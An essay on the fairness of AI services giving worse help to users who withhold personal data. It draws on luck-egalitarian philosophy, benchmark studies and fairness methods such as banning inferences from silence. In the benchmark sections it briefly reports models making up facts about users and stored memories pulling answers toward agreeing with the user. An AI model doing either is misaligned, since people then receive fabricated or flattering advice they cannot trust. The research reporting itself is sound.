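# Chosen and forced nondisclosure: is worse AI service for people who withhold data fair?

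## Withholding data from an AI, and the two kinds of luck

Many AI services tailor their answers to the user. An assistant that has a user's city, diet and calendar can suggest a local restaurant that suits her diet, on a night when she is free. Without those facts, it can only give her generic advice. So people who share personal data (sharers) tend to get better service than people who withhold it (withholders). The service gap is the difference between the service a person would get by disclosing and the service the same person gets by withholding.

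Is that gap a fair result of the withholder's choice, or an injustice? Some people had an acceptable way to disclose and preferred not to, which makes theirs a chosen nondisclosure. For others, every way of disclosing was unacceptable or impossible, perhaps because the wrong person might have found out where they live. Theirs is a forced nondisclosure, so the gap can't be defended by saying that nobody made them withhold. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about when someone who ends up worse off has a complaint of justice, and much of that argument is about whether the loss came from a gamble the person took or from bad luck they didn't choose to risk.

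### How personal data reaches an AI service

Users type in much of the data themselves. A user who asks about a rash describes the rash, and a user who wants a letter to her landlord supplies an address. Services also keep data for later use. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance written by the user), stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food, which may shape the answer when she later asks what to have for lunch.

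Users can withhold data to different degrees. A user can switch memory off, disconnect an email account or open a temporary chat that uses no stored information, and still type in a fact needed for one question. It is harder to remove a fact after sharing it than to withhold it from the start. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat may leave behind a separate memory made from it, and that disconnecting an app does not delete earlier conversations that used the app's content.

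Identity checks are different because the provider uses the data to decide who may have a feature, not to improve answers. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* states that people who try to use "certain capabilities" of Claude may have to present a physical government photo ID and take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies or digital IDs, and it promises not to train its models on the data it collects. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* reserves the right to require verification before giving access to certain products, features or models, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* adds that the company can make no exceptions. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), an Anthropic spokesman said that an ID rule due to take effect on July 8, 2026 applied to a small subset of users whose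 accounts had been flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal.

OpenAI also estimates users' ages, which they may have withheld or given without proof. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes how the company predicts whether an account holder is under 18 from signals such as the general topics of conversation, the hours of use and the age of the account. An adult wrongly classed as a teenager is moved to a version with extra content safeguards and some feature limits. To lift these restrictions, she can show her face or a government ID to Persona, an outside verification company, which passes on her age but not the document. An adult who cannot safely do either may stay on the restricted version. Her service is worse because of a rule, since the assistant could have answered her well without the ID.

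Refusing to let a company train on one's data is different from withholding data from one's own session. Data in a session informs the answer the user is about to get, while the developer uses training data to adjust the model, which changes the answers everyone gets later. A user can tell a chatbot about her illness, get advice that takes it into account, and still refuse to let the developer train on the conversation. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes memory and training as "separate settings", and BYU, a university in Utah, tells ChatGPT users that turning training off will not change their experience. This kind of refusal does not make the user's service worse, so it raises no question of whether worse service is fair.

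Users can't always keep their chats out of training. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the privacy policies of six large American developers as of May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default; most let users opt out, but some did not. OpenAI has an opt-out, with an exception for Trusted Access, a set of programs for more sensitive work. During sessions in one of these programs, Daybreak, OpenAI may use the content to improve its models even if the user has switched training off. OpenAI says this helps strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse.

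Ordinary users complain of similar bundling. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of harms that people attribute to AI, collects social media comments. One person objects that an email feature required permission to train on all of their emails, and plans to leave the provider after 20 years. Another says a company would not let them opt out without screenshots showing that its models held their personal information. The commenters may have misread the terms. But where a provider does tie a feature to training, users who refuse the training lose the feature, so refusal does create a service gap.

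### Option luck and brute luck

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of luck in the second part of his 1981 article *What Is Equality?*, quoted in *Luck egalitarianism* (Brouwer and Kloeg, 2025). Option luck is "how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", meaning whether someone comes out ahead or behind after taking a particular risk they "should have anticipated and might have declined". Brute luck is "how risks fall out that are not in that sense deliberate gambles".

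The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* gives the standard examples of both kinds of luck. A woman who buys a winning lottery ticket has good option luck, while one who suddenly goes blind from a genetic condition has bad brute luck, because she could not have declined the risk.

Insurance complicates the second case. Suppose the woman could have bought affordable cover against blindness and decided not to. Going blind is still brute luck, but on Dworkin's account, her ending up poorer than people who insured results from a gamble she took. If cover was unavailable or unreasonably expensive, her poverty is at least partly brute luck. Similarly, a person who is in danger through no fault of her own may have little complaint about poor service if she turned down a safe and easy way to disclose her data. She has a stronger complaint if the only safe way requires a lawyer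 and three weeks of paperwork.

Luck egalitarians build a theory of justice on this distinction. They hold that an inequality is unjust when the people who are worse off neither chose it nor brought it on themselves through some fault. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson coined the name in 1999 to attack the view, and Dworkin, whom many regard as its founder, disowned the label. Most luck egalitarians want governments to correct for the effects of brute luck but not option luck, though a few would correct for both. On the usual view, as Brouwer and Kloeg explain, someone who loses a house to a meteorite should get compensation, but an investor who loses money on the stock exchange should not.

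Dworkin would let the investor's loss stand because people should "pay the price of the life they have decided to lead". Suppose two people have the same savings, and one buys lottery tickets while the other leaves the money in the bank. The saver gives up any chance of the prize in exchange for safety. If the gambler loses and the state refunds his stake, he has had both the chance and the safety, at someone else's expense. Compensating the blind woman is not unfair in this way, because she got nothing in exchange for her risk. Dworkin also argued, in a formula that *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) repeats, that a distribution should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". It may reflect a decision to invest or to take better-paid work, but not the talents a person happened to be born with.

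Someone who withholds data knowing exactly how much worse the service will be is accepting worse service in exchange for privacy, with no luck involved. Luck egalitarians excuse the resulting inequality, as they excuse a gambler's, because the person chose it when he had an alternative.

### The equal-interests AI

Luck egalitarians mostly address governments, and a company that runs a chatbot may reply that it owes its users only what the contract promises. Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, disputes this for at least some systems. He argues that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI that helps to run a society's basic institutions, and that these norms require fair outcomes and particular attention to the worst-off. How far his argument applies to ordinary consumer products is open to doubt.

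A thought experiment avoids the company's reply by considering an equal-interests AI, which is designed to secure every individual's interests equally. It has no shareholders and no reason to gather data except to serve people. A person's interests are whatever makes her life go better or worse, so someone who withholds data has an interest both in good answers and in staying safe and unwatched. Her interests count as much as anyone else's, even though she has shared less. The AI may still give people different outputs, since a diabetic and a marathon runner need different meal plans.

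"Equally" could mean that the system gives each person's interests the same weight when they compete, or that it brings everyone up to the same level. These readings have different implications when one person takes far more resources to serve than another, as someone who has told the system very little often does.

Nobody has built such an AI, and it is only one candidate for what AI developers should aim at. Gabriel himself, with the philosopher Geoff Keeling, argues that developers should align AI with whatever principles come out of fair processes, a view summarised in the University of Oxford's *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). The equal-interests AI's principle is stipulated without such a process, which makes it a poor model for developers but a useful test case. If even an AI that aimed only at everyone's good would give worse service to people who withhold data, then a gap in service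 does not by itself prove that a commercial provider has wronged anyone.

### Ana, Ben and Cara

The problem is easier to understand through an example of three invented people. They use the same assistant for the same kinds of request and withhold the same four facts: home address, employer, medical history and weekly schedule.

Ana has left a violent partner, who could find her if he learned her address or schedule. Ben knows that nothing bad would happen to him if he disclosed his data, but he dislikes being profiled. He resembles the email user who would rather leave a provider than let it train on his messages. Cara has an illness, and her employer might learn of it.

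On an invented 100-point scale of service quality, each of the three would get 90 by disclosing and gets 66 by withholding. The 24-point gap is a little over a quarter of the service each could have had. A single score is a simplification, since real service is good at some things and bad at others, and two people may disagree about which matter. The scores are the same for all three because the assistant is missing the same data in each case and has no information about why.

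A luck egalitarian would want to treat them differently. Ben could have had the 90 by accepting some discomfort, so his 24-point loss looks like one he chose to bear. Ana could have had it only by risking violence, and that risk was never a gamble she took for gain. Cara's case is harder, because it depends on how likely her employer would be to find out, what he would then do, and whether she could tell the assistant about her illness without his learning of it.

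A full judgement must first consider the size and causes of the gap in service. Size matters because a withholder who loses nothing has no complaint about worse service, and a 24-point gap is a more serious grievance than a two-point gap. Part of the gap may be information loss, which arises only because the system lacks the data. Part may come from an imposed limit, a restriction that the provider places on withholders and could technically lift without the data, as with the adult stuck on the teenagers' version. Part may also come from an inference from silence, where the system draws a conclusion about Ben solely because he withheld data. When Ben kept his address to himself, he accepted advice that ignores it, but it is much less obvious that he accepted imposed limits or inferences from his silence.

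So it must be clear which losses a person was supposedly choosing before one can test whether they chose them. The next question is what the provider owes Ana, Cara and even Ben, who may have a claim to some minimum of service however freely he chose. Delivering what is owed is a separate problem, because Ana cannot prove that her silence is forced without revealing much of what she is trying to hide. Law comes last, since a legislature may have forbidden a fair gap in service or permitted an unfair one.

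## Measuring how much worse the service is

The 24 points that Ana, Ben and Cara each lose are invented. With a real assistant, somebody has to measure the loss, and simply comparing people who share their data with people who withhold it gives the wrong answer.

### The same person, with and without the data

As a formula, one person's service gap is:

gap = E[value of the service with her data] − E[value of the service without it]

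E stands for the expected value, which is an average over everything that varies by chance. An assistant may answer the same question well on Monday and badly on Tuesday, and only some of a person's requests depend on the missing facts. Ana's missing address ruins the answer when she asks for a restaurant near her home, but makes no difference when she asks for a French translation. Her scores of 90 and 66 are averages over requests like these. The gap can also be negative, which means she would get worse service by disclosing.

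The gap in average scores between users who share their data and users who withhold it can overstate the effect of withholding, because withholders may ask harder questions. Suppose sharers average 90 and withholders 60. If many of the withholders have complicated illnesses or legal trouble, they might average only 72 even if they shared everything. Then 18 of the 30 points would come from the harder questions and 12 from withholding.

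People who share their data will rarely be like those who withhold it, because people don't decide at random whether to share. Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, assume that each person discloses whatever gives her the largest benefit from better predictions after subtracting what she loses by disclosing. On that assumption, sharers gain a lot from disclosure or lose little by it. A withholder may be someone who would gain almost nothing, or someone like Ana, who would gain a good deal but lose more.

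A paired test avoids the problem. The tester sends the same request to the same model twice, once with the facts and once without, and a judge who knows the facts scores both answers. Whatever makes the person's questions hard is present in both runs, so it cancels out.

Nobody can run the first half of the test on Ana, because she hasn't shared the facts. Testers instead take people who did share their data and hide it from the model, or they write fictional profiles. The result applies to Ana only as far as those people or profiles resemble her.

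### Accuracy, fit, safety and access

A single score out of 100 can fall for different reasons. The service may become less accurate, as when a medical risk calculator gives the wrong prediction. It may fit the person less well, since even an accurate list of excellent restaurants is useless if they are in the wrong city. The advice may become less safe, as when an assistant writes a marathon plan for someone whose heart condition it doesn't know about. Or the person may lose access to a feature, like the adult who stays on the teenagers' version because she cannot safely show her ID.

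A tester can find a loss of access by checking which features each user has. The other three kinds of loss need a paired test of the answers, and one can get worse without the others. Someone who withholds data might get advice that is as safe as anyone else's but much blander. To report one combined score, a provider has to decide how much each kind of loss matters.

### When most people need one answer and a few need another

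Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question. The right answer is X for 900 of them and Y for the other 100, because of some fact about them that the system doesn't have. A generic system that can give only one answer will give X, since that is right for most people. If a right answer scores 100 and a wrong one scores 0, everyone would get 100 if the system had the fact. When people withhold it, the majority still get 100, while the minority get 0 and so lose the full value of the service.

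The average gap is 10 points, but none of the 1,000 people has a gap of that size. A provider that published this figure would lead most people to think they lose something when they don't, and the rest to underestimate their loss.

The average is even more misleading if the minority withhold more often. Suppose the fact is a stigmatized illness, and that 50 of the 100 people with it withhold, as do 50 of the 900 people without it. Half of the withholders get the wrong answer, so their average gap is 50 points. A provider that tested its 900 sharers by hiding their data would miss this, because only 50 of them need Y and the test would show an average loss of under 6 points.

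All this assumes that a wrong answer is useless but harmless. If X would put the minority in hospital, a sensible generic system would give everyone more cautious advice, so the majority would also lose by withholding data.

### What language models lose without a profile

In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, on 14,000 scenarios from seven areas of life, including health, money and relationships. Each scenario pairs a question, such as whether to leave a partner of five years whom the user still loves, with a ten-item user profile that includes age, job, emotional state and any history of self-harm. The models answered each question with and without the profile. GPT-4o then scored every answer from 1 to 5, and it saw the full profile even when the answering model had not. Answers averaged 2.79 without the profile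 and 4.00 with it. On a sample of 350 cases, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores.

That is a large gap, but some of it comes from the scoring method, which averages how well an answer handles the user's particular risks, how much empathy it shows and how closely it matches her situation. A model that hasn't seen the profile can hardly do well on the last of these. All six models also handled risk better with the profile, so the 1.2 points reflect answers that were both less safe and less tailored without it.

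The sample also leans towards people who share personal information. Half of the scenarios came from Reddit posts, and Wu and colleagues kept only profiles in which they could fill at least seven of the ten items, about 0.4% of the total. People who reveal that much on Reddit may not resemble Ana.

Newer models have the same weakness. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that accept images, including GPT-5, on 5,181 scenarios. Each scenario has a photo, a question and a hidden user profile that can make ordinary advice dangerous, such as a nut allergy when the user asks about food. Without the profile, no model scored above 2.6 out of 5 in any of the 12 domains, and every model improved with it. Because Sun and colleagues designed the profiles to make generic advice risky, the gap for a typical user is probably smaller.

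How much a person loses by withholding data seems to depend on how vulnerable she is. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients at low, medium and high vulnerability. A judge model scored the safety of each answer on a 7-point scale, once without knowing who was asking and once with a profile. When the judge had the profile, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients, but stayed at 5 or rose towards 6 for clients at low vulnerability.

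In this first experiment, the answer stays the same and only the information given to the judge model changes, so it measures how much danger a tester misses by ignoring who is asking, not the service gap. The second experiment comes closer to measuring that gap, because Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to the question, so that the models could use them. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, while the score for those at low vulnerability hardly changed. No human experts checked the judge model's scores, and Kempermann and colleagues warn against relying on the exact sizes of these effects.

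Vulnerability in these profiles means problems such as debt, isolation and chronic illness, some of which are also reasons to withhold data. Some of the people who lose most by withholding may therefore also have the most to fear from disclosing, but none of these experiments recruited people who actually withhold data.

### When sharing makes the service worse

Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, gave five models 30 requests for advice on behalf of 10 invented people, with and without stored facts about the person. They also tried adding a checklist of the kinds of fact that a model might be missing, such as the user's health, her dependants and what she has already tried. The checklist on its own contains no information about her. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

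| What the model had | Answers with fabricated information | Answers with harmful advice | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither facts nor checklist | 0.3% | 14.3% | 3.2 |
| Facts only | 6.5% | 9.1% | 3.6 |
| Checklist only | 0.1% | 5.0% | 3.1 |
| Facts and checklist | 2.7% | 5.4% | 3.4 |

With the facts alone, the models gave more useful and less harmful advice than with no facts, but they also made more things up. Litvak and Liu's explanation is that a model with a few facts about someone guesses at the rest of her life, where a model with none would not guess.

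The checklist matters more to withholders. All five models gave less harmful advice when they had the checklist but no information about the user than when they had only the facts. When both groups get the checklist, the gap in harmful advice disappears, but sharers still get answers rated about 0.4 points more useful. Much of the danger in the generic answers evidently came from models ignoring missing information. A provider can correct that without collecting any data, but it is harder to make up for the answers being less tailored to the user. The tests used small numbers of invented people and another model as the judge, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

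Stored facts can also distort answers to unrelated questions. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with memories of the user. The median failure rate was 53% in tests for irrelevant memories leaking into an answer, and 97% in tests for whether a memory of the user's beliefs or identity pulled the answer towards agreeing with her. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memory and question that would trigger failures, so everyday rates must be lower.

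*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. Agents with and without memory worked through the same emails in the same order. Those without memory consistently gave fewer unsafe responses, so their service was better on that measure.

Joren and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that simple prediction models can do this to whole groups. They give an example with 101 people and a yes-or-no prediction. A generic model that ignores age and sex predicts no for everyone and makes 50 errors. A personalised model that uses both makes only 24, but all of them are for older women, for whom the generic model made none. Young men get the same correct prediction from either model, so they gain nothing by sharing their data. If those two groups withhold their data and the other two share theirs, nobody gets a wrong prediction.

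They call this effect "worsenalization". In five of six real clinical datasets, a standard personalised model made predictions detectably worse for at least one group. The losses were small, at most 1.3 percentage points. The gains could also be uneven. In a dataset on deaths in intensive care, Joren and colleagues estimated that patients with HIV who were 30 or older would gain 21.5% in accuracy by also reporting their age, while younger ones would gain nothing.

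The proposed solution is a "participatory system", which lets people choose what to report and shows them the expected gain before they choose. Anyone who opts out is supposed to get at least the accuracy of a generic model built without the personal attributes. The system therefore can't guess a missing answer and treat the guess as the person's own, because a wrong guess can make the result worse than the generic model's. The size of a service gap thus depends partly on what the provider has built for people who withhold data.

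Even where data does help, a withholder may not lose much. In *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics*, Ioannidis, Montanari and colleagues (2014) designed a recommendation service whose users distort their ratings before sending them, so that the service can't work out a private attribute such as gender, age or political affiliation. The distortion reduced the accuracy of the service's predictions by only 2–5%. Those users were still sending ratings, and hiding one attribute affects a service much less than hiding an address, an employer, a medical history and a schedule together. Still, a provider that blames worse service on missing data should have to show how much withholding those particular facts worsens the service for the people who withhold them.

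### Clarifying questions and hypotheticals

Wu and colleagues built an agent that decides, after each reply, whether it has enough information to give advice and, if not, which of the ten profile items to ask for next. It asked an average of 2.7 questions and raised the score from 2.86 to 3.77, about three-quarters of the improvement from the full profile in their main experiment, which had a slightly different starting point. A user willing to give two or three facts but not ten could recover most of what she loses by withholding all ten.

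The simulated users in that test never refused to answer, though. When Wu and colleagues tested the items one at a time, the most valuable were emotional state, mental health and history of self-harm, which are among the things people might least want to tell a company. Asking Ana for her address doesn't help her either, because she has already decided that she can't give it.

Most models rarely ask for clarification. Those in Sun and colleagues' test answered straight away 86–99% of the time. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognise an ambiguous question but seldom ask what the user meant, and that they ask even less when they have retrieved background material. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, gives examples. One model often considered in its reasoning whether to ask, then guessed. Another agent, booking a round trip for a user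 who had named no dates, left the app's pre-filled dates in place.

The newest models ask clarifying questions more often, but still not often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that use a computer for simulated users, who leave out requirements mostly in tasks where they want information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8% of the time, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions that the models asked across all tasks, 24% concerned something the user had left out and 53% concerned something they had already said.

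Even a well-aimed question often failed to help. After asking one, the agents met the missing requirement in 10 of 33 information tasks (30%), against 61% for the same requirements when they worked from the original request. In one case the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024. Questions helped more on tasks where the agent had to carry out an action, with the requirement met in 14 of 20 (70%).

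A person who doesn't want to answer questions about herself can ask a hypothetical question instead. Cara might ask what someone with her illness should consider before taking a job with night shifts, without saying that she has it. If the model handles the hypothetical as carefully as it would handle her own case, she gets the better answer without disclosing anything about herself. None of these experiments tested how much of the gap this closes. An easy way to test it would be to add a third run to the paired test, with the same request and the same fact about an unnamed person.

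Some limits of hypotheticals are clear without an experiment. The user must know which facts matter, and someone who has never heard that grapefruit interferes with her medicine won't think to mention the medicine when she asks about breakfast. A hypothetical also works better for a diagnosis than for a delivery address, because a courier needs the real address. And if Cara asks about the same illness every week for a year, anyone who reads her chats will work out that she has it.

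## Finding out why the service is worse

A paired test measures how much worse the service gets when a person withholds data, but it doesn't show why. To find the cause, a tester has to run intermediate versions of the service, changing one thing at a time.

### Splitting the 24 points

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all leave their profiles blank. The assistant can't tailor its answers because it has no record of where they live or when they are free. Most people with blank profiles are only trying the product out, so the assistant also treats all three as casual users and gives them short, basic answers. The provider also restricts file uploads to users with complete profiles.

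A tester can separate these causes by starting from the full service and making it worse in stages:

| Version of the service | Score | Points lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete profile | 90 | | |
| No profile, and the model doesn't know why | 78 | 12 | Information loss |
| The model also knows that the user declined to fill it in | 70 | 8 | Inference from silence |
| The provider also switches off file uploads | 66 | 4 | Imposed limit |

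The split is the same for all three people because the assistant treats all blank profiles alike. It wrongly guesses that each of them is a casual user.

A tester can check whether a chatbot draws inferences from silence by changing one sentence in its instructions, telling it either that nobody asked the user for her medical history or that she declined to give it. The model has the same facts about her in both cases, so any consistent difference between the answers comes from the refusal. With a prediction model, the tester can train a second model without the optional data and compare the two models' predictions for people who withheld it. A provider can measure the effect of an imposed limit by lifting it on a test account that has disclosed nothing. Outsiders can't do that, but they can often find the limit described in the company's help pages.

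The order of the tests can change the result. If some of the short answers are about uploaded files, switching uploads off first leaves fewer short answers that can do harm. The limit would then account for more than 4 of the 24 points and the inference for fewer than 8. A careful tester would try both orders and report the range.

If the provider tells Ben that it can't personalise answers without data, it has explained only 12 of his 24 points, because the other 12 come from how it uses the fact that he refused.

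### How a blank becomes evidence

A blank answer is informative when the people who skip the question differ from those who answer it. Suppose 200 of a service's 1,000 users have a certain illness, and the service asks about it in an optional question. If 60% of the ill users and 20% of the healthy users skip the question, 120 ill people and 160 healthy people leave it blank. Someone who skipped it then has a 43% chance of being ill, compared with 20% for users in general.

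A model can learn this inference without anyone programming it. Developers often replace missing values with zeros before training a prediction model. If zeros are more common among ill people in the training data, the model will predict illness more often when it gets a zero.

If young people skip a question about their health more often than old people, but the ill and the healthy within each age group skip it equally often, a blank gives no further information about health to a system that already has the user's age. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". Data is unlikely to be missing at random when people withhold it because it would count against them.

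### Unravelling

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how buyers can draw steadily worse conclusions from the silence of sellers who know the quality of their goods, until no seller gains by staying silent. The argument also works for personal data. Suppose five customers will cost a health insurer $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000 a year. Each can prove her cost for free with data from a fitness tracker, and the insurer charges each customer what it expects her to cost.

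1. At first nobody discloses, so everyone pays the average, $3,000.
2. The $1,000 and $2,000 customers disclose, because they will pay less.
3. The three silent customers now cost $4,000 on average, so the insurer charges them that. The $3,000 customer can save money by disclosing, and does.
4. The average for the last two is $4,500, so the $4,000 customer discloses as well.
5. Only the $5,000 customer is still silent, and the insurer can work out exactly what she is hiding.

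The insurer never required anyone to disclose. The $3,000 customer had no reason to disclose at the start, and did so only because healthier customers already had. By the end, anyone who keeps her data private has to pay as much as the least healthy customer.

In *Unraveling Privacy*, the legal scholar Scott Peppet (2011) applied this argument to privacy and warned of a "full-disclosure future" in which people volunteer their data to prove that they are good risks. A right to refuse would offer little protection then, because refusing would count against the person who did it. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, people who try to keep secrets look as if they have "something to hide".

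Unravelling is complete only if proof is free, the insurer knows that every customer could supply it, and customers care only about price. If each customer would pay $600 to keep her data private, the process stops a step early. The $4,000 customer stays silent and pays $4,500, because disclosing would cost her the equivalent of $4,600.

It also stops early if someone can't disclose at all. Suppose the $1,000 customer is Ana, who is afraid to wear a tracker that records where she runs. The $2,000 and $3,000 customers still disclose. The $4,000 customer doesn't, because Ana's low costs bring the average for the silent group down to $3,333. Ana pays more than three times what she costs, and the excess subsidises the two least healthy customers. An insurer that had never considered cases like hers would assume she was the least healthy customer and charge her $5,000.

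### Banning the inference

*I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to stop a model from penalizing people for withholding data. Its main example is also a health insurer. The insurer has every customer's state and insurance plan, and customers may add a fitness score from an app. People who wear smartwatches tend to exercise more, so the insurer could guess at a customer's fitness just from whether she uses the app.

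In the example, three customers live in New South Wales and have the basic plan. Two share fitness scores of 87% and 92%, and their treatment costs $3,000 and $5,000. The third doesn't share a score, and her treatment costs $64,000. A standard model trained on these records would quote $64,000 to the next customer with the same state and plan who doesn't share a score. A model given only the state and plan would quote $24,000, the average of all three. Leemann and colleagues argue that that customer should be quoted $24,000.

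Their ban on the inference, which they call the Availability Inference Restriction, has two conditions. The first is that a prediction about a withholder may depend only on her base data, here the state and plan. That isn't enough by itself, because the insurer could use a separate formula for withholders, fitted to past withholders, and arrive at $64,000 again. So the second condition is that predictions about withholders must be no more accurate, on average, than those of the best model that has only base data:

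E[L(g(B), Y) | A = 0] ≥ E[L(f\*(B), Y) | A = 0]

B is the base data, Y is the true outcome, and A = 0 means the person withheld data. L measures the error of a prediction, g is the formula used for withholders, and f\* is the best base-data model for the whole population. The limit on accuracy is based on the reasoning that a formula can beat f\* on withholders only by using information about them that they didn't agree to give.

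Leemann and colleagues then prove which predictor is the most accurate of those that obey the ban. They call it Protected User Consent. When error is measured by squaring it, the predictor is:

- for a withholder: E[Y | b], the average outcome for everyone with the same base data b
- for a sharer: E[Y | b, A = 1, z], the average outcome for sharers with the same base data and the same optional data z

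The quote is $24,000 because "everyone" includes the sharers. Another fairness rule, conditional statistical parity, would give the withholder the average prediction for sharers with the same base data, which is $4,000 here. Leemann and colleagues show that this rule can make a model less accurate overall than one that never collected the optional data. In theory, Protected User Consent avoids this problem because it is as accurate as the best base-data model for withholders and at least as accurate for sharers.

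To build such a predictor, a developer changes the training data but not the type of model. For every record with a fitness score, she adds a copy with the score deleted and the treatment cost kept. In New South Wales, the records without a score now have costs of $3,000, $5,000 and $64,000, so the model predicts their average, $24,000, when the score is missing. Missing scores are no longer associated with high costs, because everyone who shared a score also appears in the data without one.

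The number of copies doubles with each optional fact, so a record with the four facts that Ana withholds has 16 versions. The method therefore also has a random form, which draws a record with k optional facts 2ᵏ times as often as a record with none, then deletes each optional fact with a probability of one half. Leemann and colleagues prove that the predictions approach Protected User Consent as the data grows, but their bound on the remaining error also doubles with each extra optional fact.

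### What the ban costs

Leemann and colleagues tested the method on eight real datasets. Two of the prediction tasks were whether a patient has diabetes, with blood glucose as the optional fact, and whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, with the number of prior offences as the optional fact. The defendants' records come from a well-known dataset called COMPAS. The "full model" in this table uses the optional data and fills the blanks with zeros:

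| | Base data only | Full model | Protected User Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes: favourable predictions for withholders | 60.3% | 45.2% | 61.2% |
| Diabetes: errors about withholders | 33.8% | 31.4% | 34.0% |
| Diabetes: errors about everyone | 29.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| COMPAS: favourable predictions for withholders | 51.2% | 32.9% | 51.3% |
| COMPAS: errors about withholders | 44.5% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
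| COMPAS: errors about everyone | 42.9% | 38.5% | 39.6% |

The full model lowered the rate of favourable predictions for withholders by 15 percentage points on diabetes and 18 on COMPAS. The new method restored the rate but made about one extra error per 100 people overall. Sharers were hardly worse off. On diabetes, their error rate was 20.2% with the protection and 19.9% without it.

The protected model loses more accuracy when people share data only if it helps them. In that version of the COMPAS test, it was wrong about 40.9% of people, compared with 36.7% for the full model. It was still more accurate than the base-data model, which was wrong about 42.9%.

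We can't tell from these figures how much real withholders lose. In six of the eight datasets, Leemann and colleagues simulated withholding by deleting values, with unfavourable values more likely to be deleted. The two datasets with real gaps describe horses with colic and a water treatment plant, so nobody in them was withholding data about themselves. The experiments do show that an ordinary model will penalise withholders when people tend to hide unfavourable information, but not how often people do this.

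The ban also costs money, which error rates don't capture. With the five customers from the unravelling example, an insurer that obeyed the ban would keep charging $3,000 to anyone who didn't disclose. Two customers would disclose, and the unravelling would stop. But the insurer would collect $12,000 and pay out $15,000. It could cover the shortfall by adding $600 to everyone's premium, which wouldn't change anyone's reason to disclose, but the healthiest customers would then pay part of the cost of other people's privacy. Someone has to pay for privacy, and Ana did in the example without the ban.

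### People who hide bad scores

Other researchers start from the opposite worry, that people will withhold data to get a result they don't deserve. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) considers applicants who leave out bad test scores. The classifier's rules determine which scores are worth hiding, and therefore which go missing. The paper presents three classifiers that remove the incentive to hide scores, including a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

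The two aims conflict. If nobody is ever to gain by hiding a score, an applicant without one must do no better than an applicant with the worst possible score. Leemann and colleagues consider this kind of rule and reject it, because it forces people to disclose data that is supposed to be optional. They argue that a provider that wants such a rule should openly make the data compulsory. Ben could comply with that requirement, and although Ana could not, she would at least know that the service is closed to her.

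Providers sometimes keep their rules secret so that people can't game them. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, examine a model in which people can't see the current classifier and adapt to a weighted average of past ones. They find that secrecy can make the decision-maker's own results worse. Their model is about people who alter their data, and the finding may not carry over to people who withhold it. Still, the finding weakens the usual excuse for not telling users how a service treats withheld data.

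### When a guess helps

On both datasets in the table, the full model made fewer errors about withholders than the protected model did. The full model treated them less favourably because, in these simulations, they were worse risks on average. Whether a more accurate guess is good for the person depends on what the system uses it for.

An insurer or a lender uses a prediction to decide something about a person. Someone who withholds bad data hopes the prediction will be wrong in her favour, while someone who withholds good data, like Ana with her $1,000 costs, pays more because she is grouped with the others. An adviser uses the prediction to help the person, who therefore usually wants it to be right.

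In the earlier example of 1,000 people with the same question, one in ten needed the uncommon answer, but half of the withholders did. An adviser that ignores silence gives every withholder the common answer and fails half of them. If it treats silence as evidence, it can give both answers and explain who needs which. Similarly, when a customer asks about a herbal remedy but won't say what medicines she takes, a pharmacist mentions the dangerous combinations. Applying Leemann and colleagues' ban to an adviser could therefore make its advice less safe for the people the ban is meant to protect.

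Leemann and colleagues also object to the inference because the company works out private facts that the person refused to give. Cara has reason to agree, since if the assistant correctly guesses that she is ill and mentions it in an answer, her employer could see that on her screen. An adviser can avoid this by making the warning conditional ("if you take blood thinners, avoid this") and not storing any conclusion about her. It could also give everybody that warning, so it wouldn't need to guess.

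The 8 points that Ana loses to inference from silence may therefore be a net figure. Some guesses might have gained her 3 points through extra warnings while others lost her 11. A provider that switched off every inference would remove the useful ones too, so a tester should check which answers got better and which got worse.

### Age and identity checks

The restrictions that AI companies place on users who haven't verified their age or identity are imposed limits, since a chatbot can write a violent story without the user's passport.

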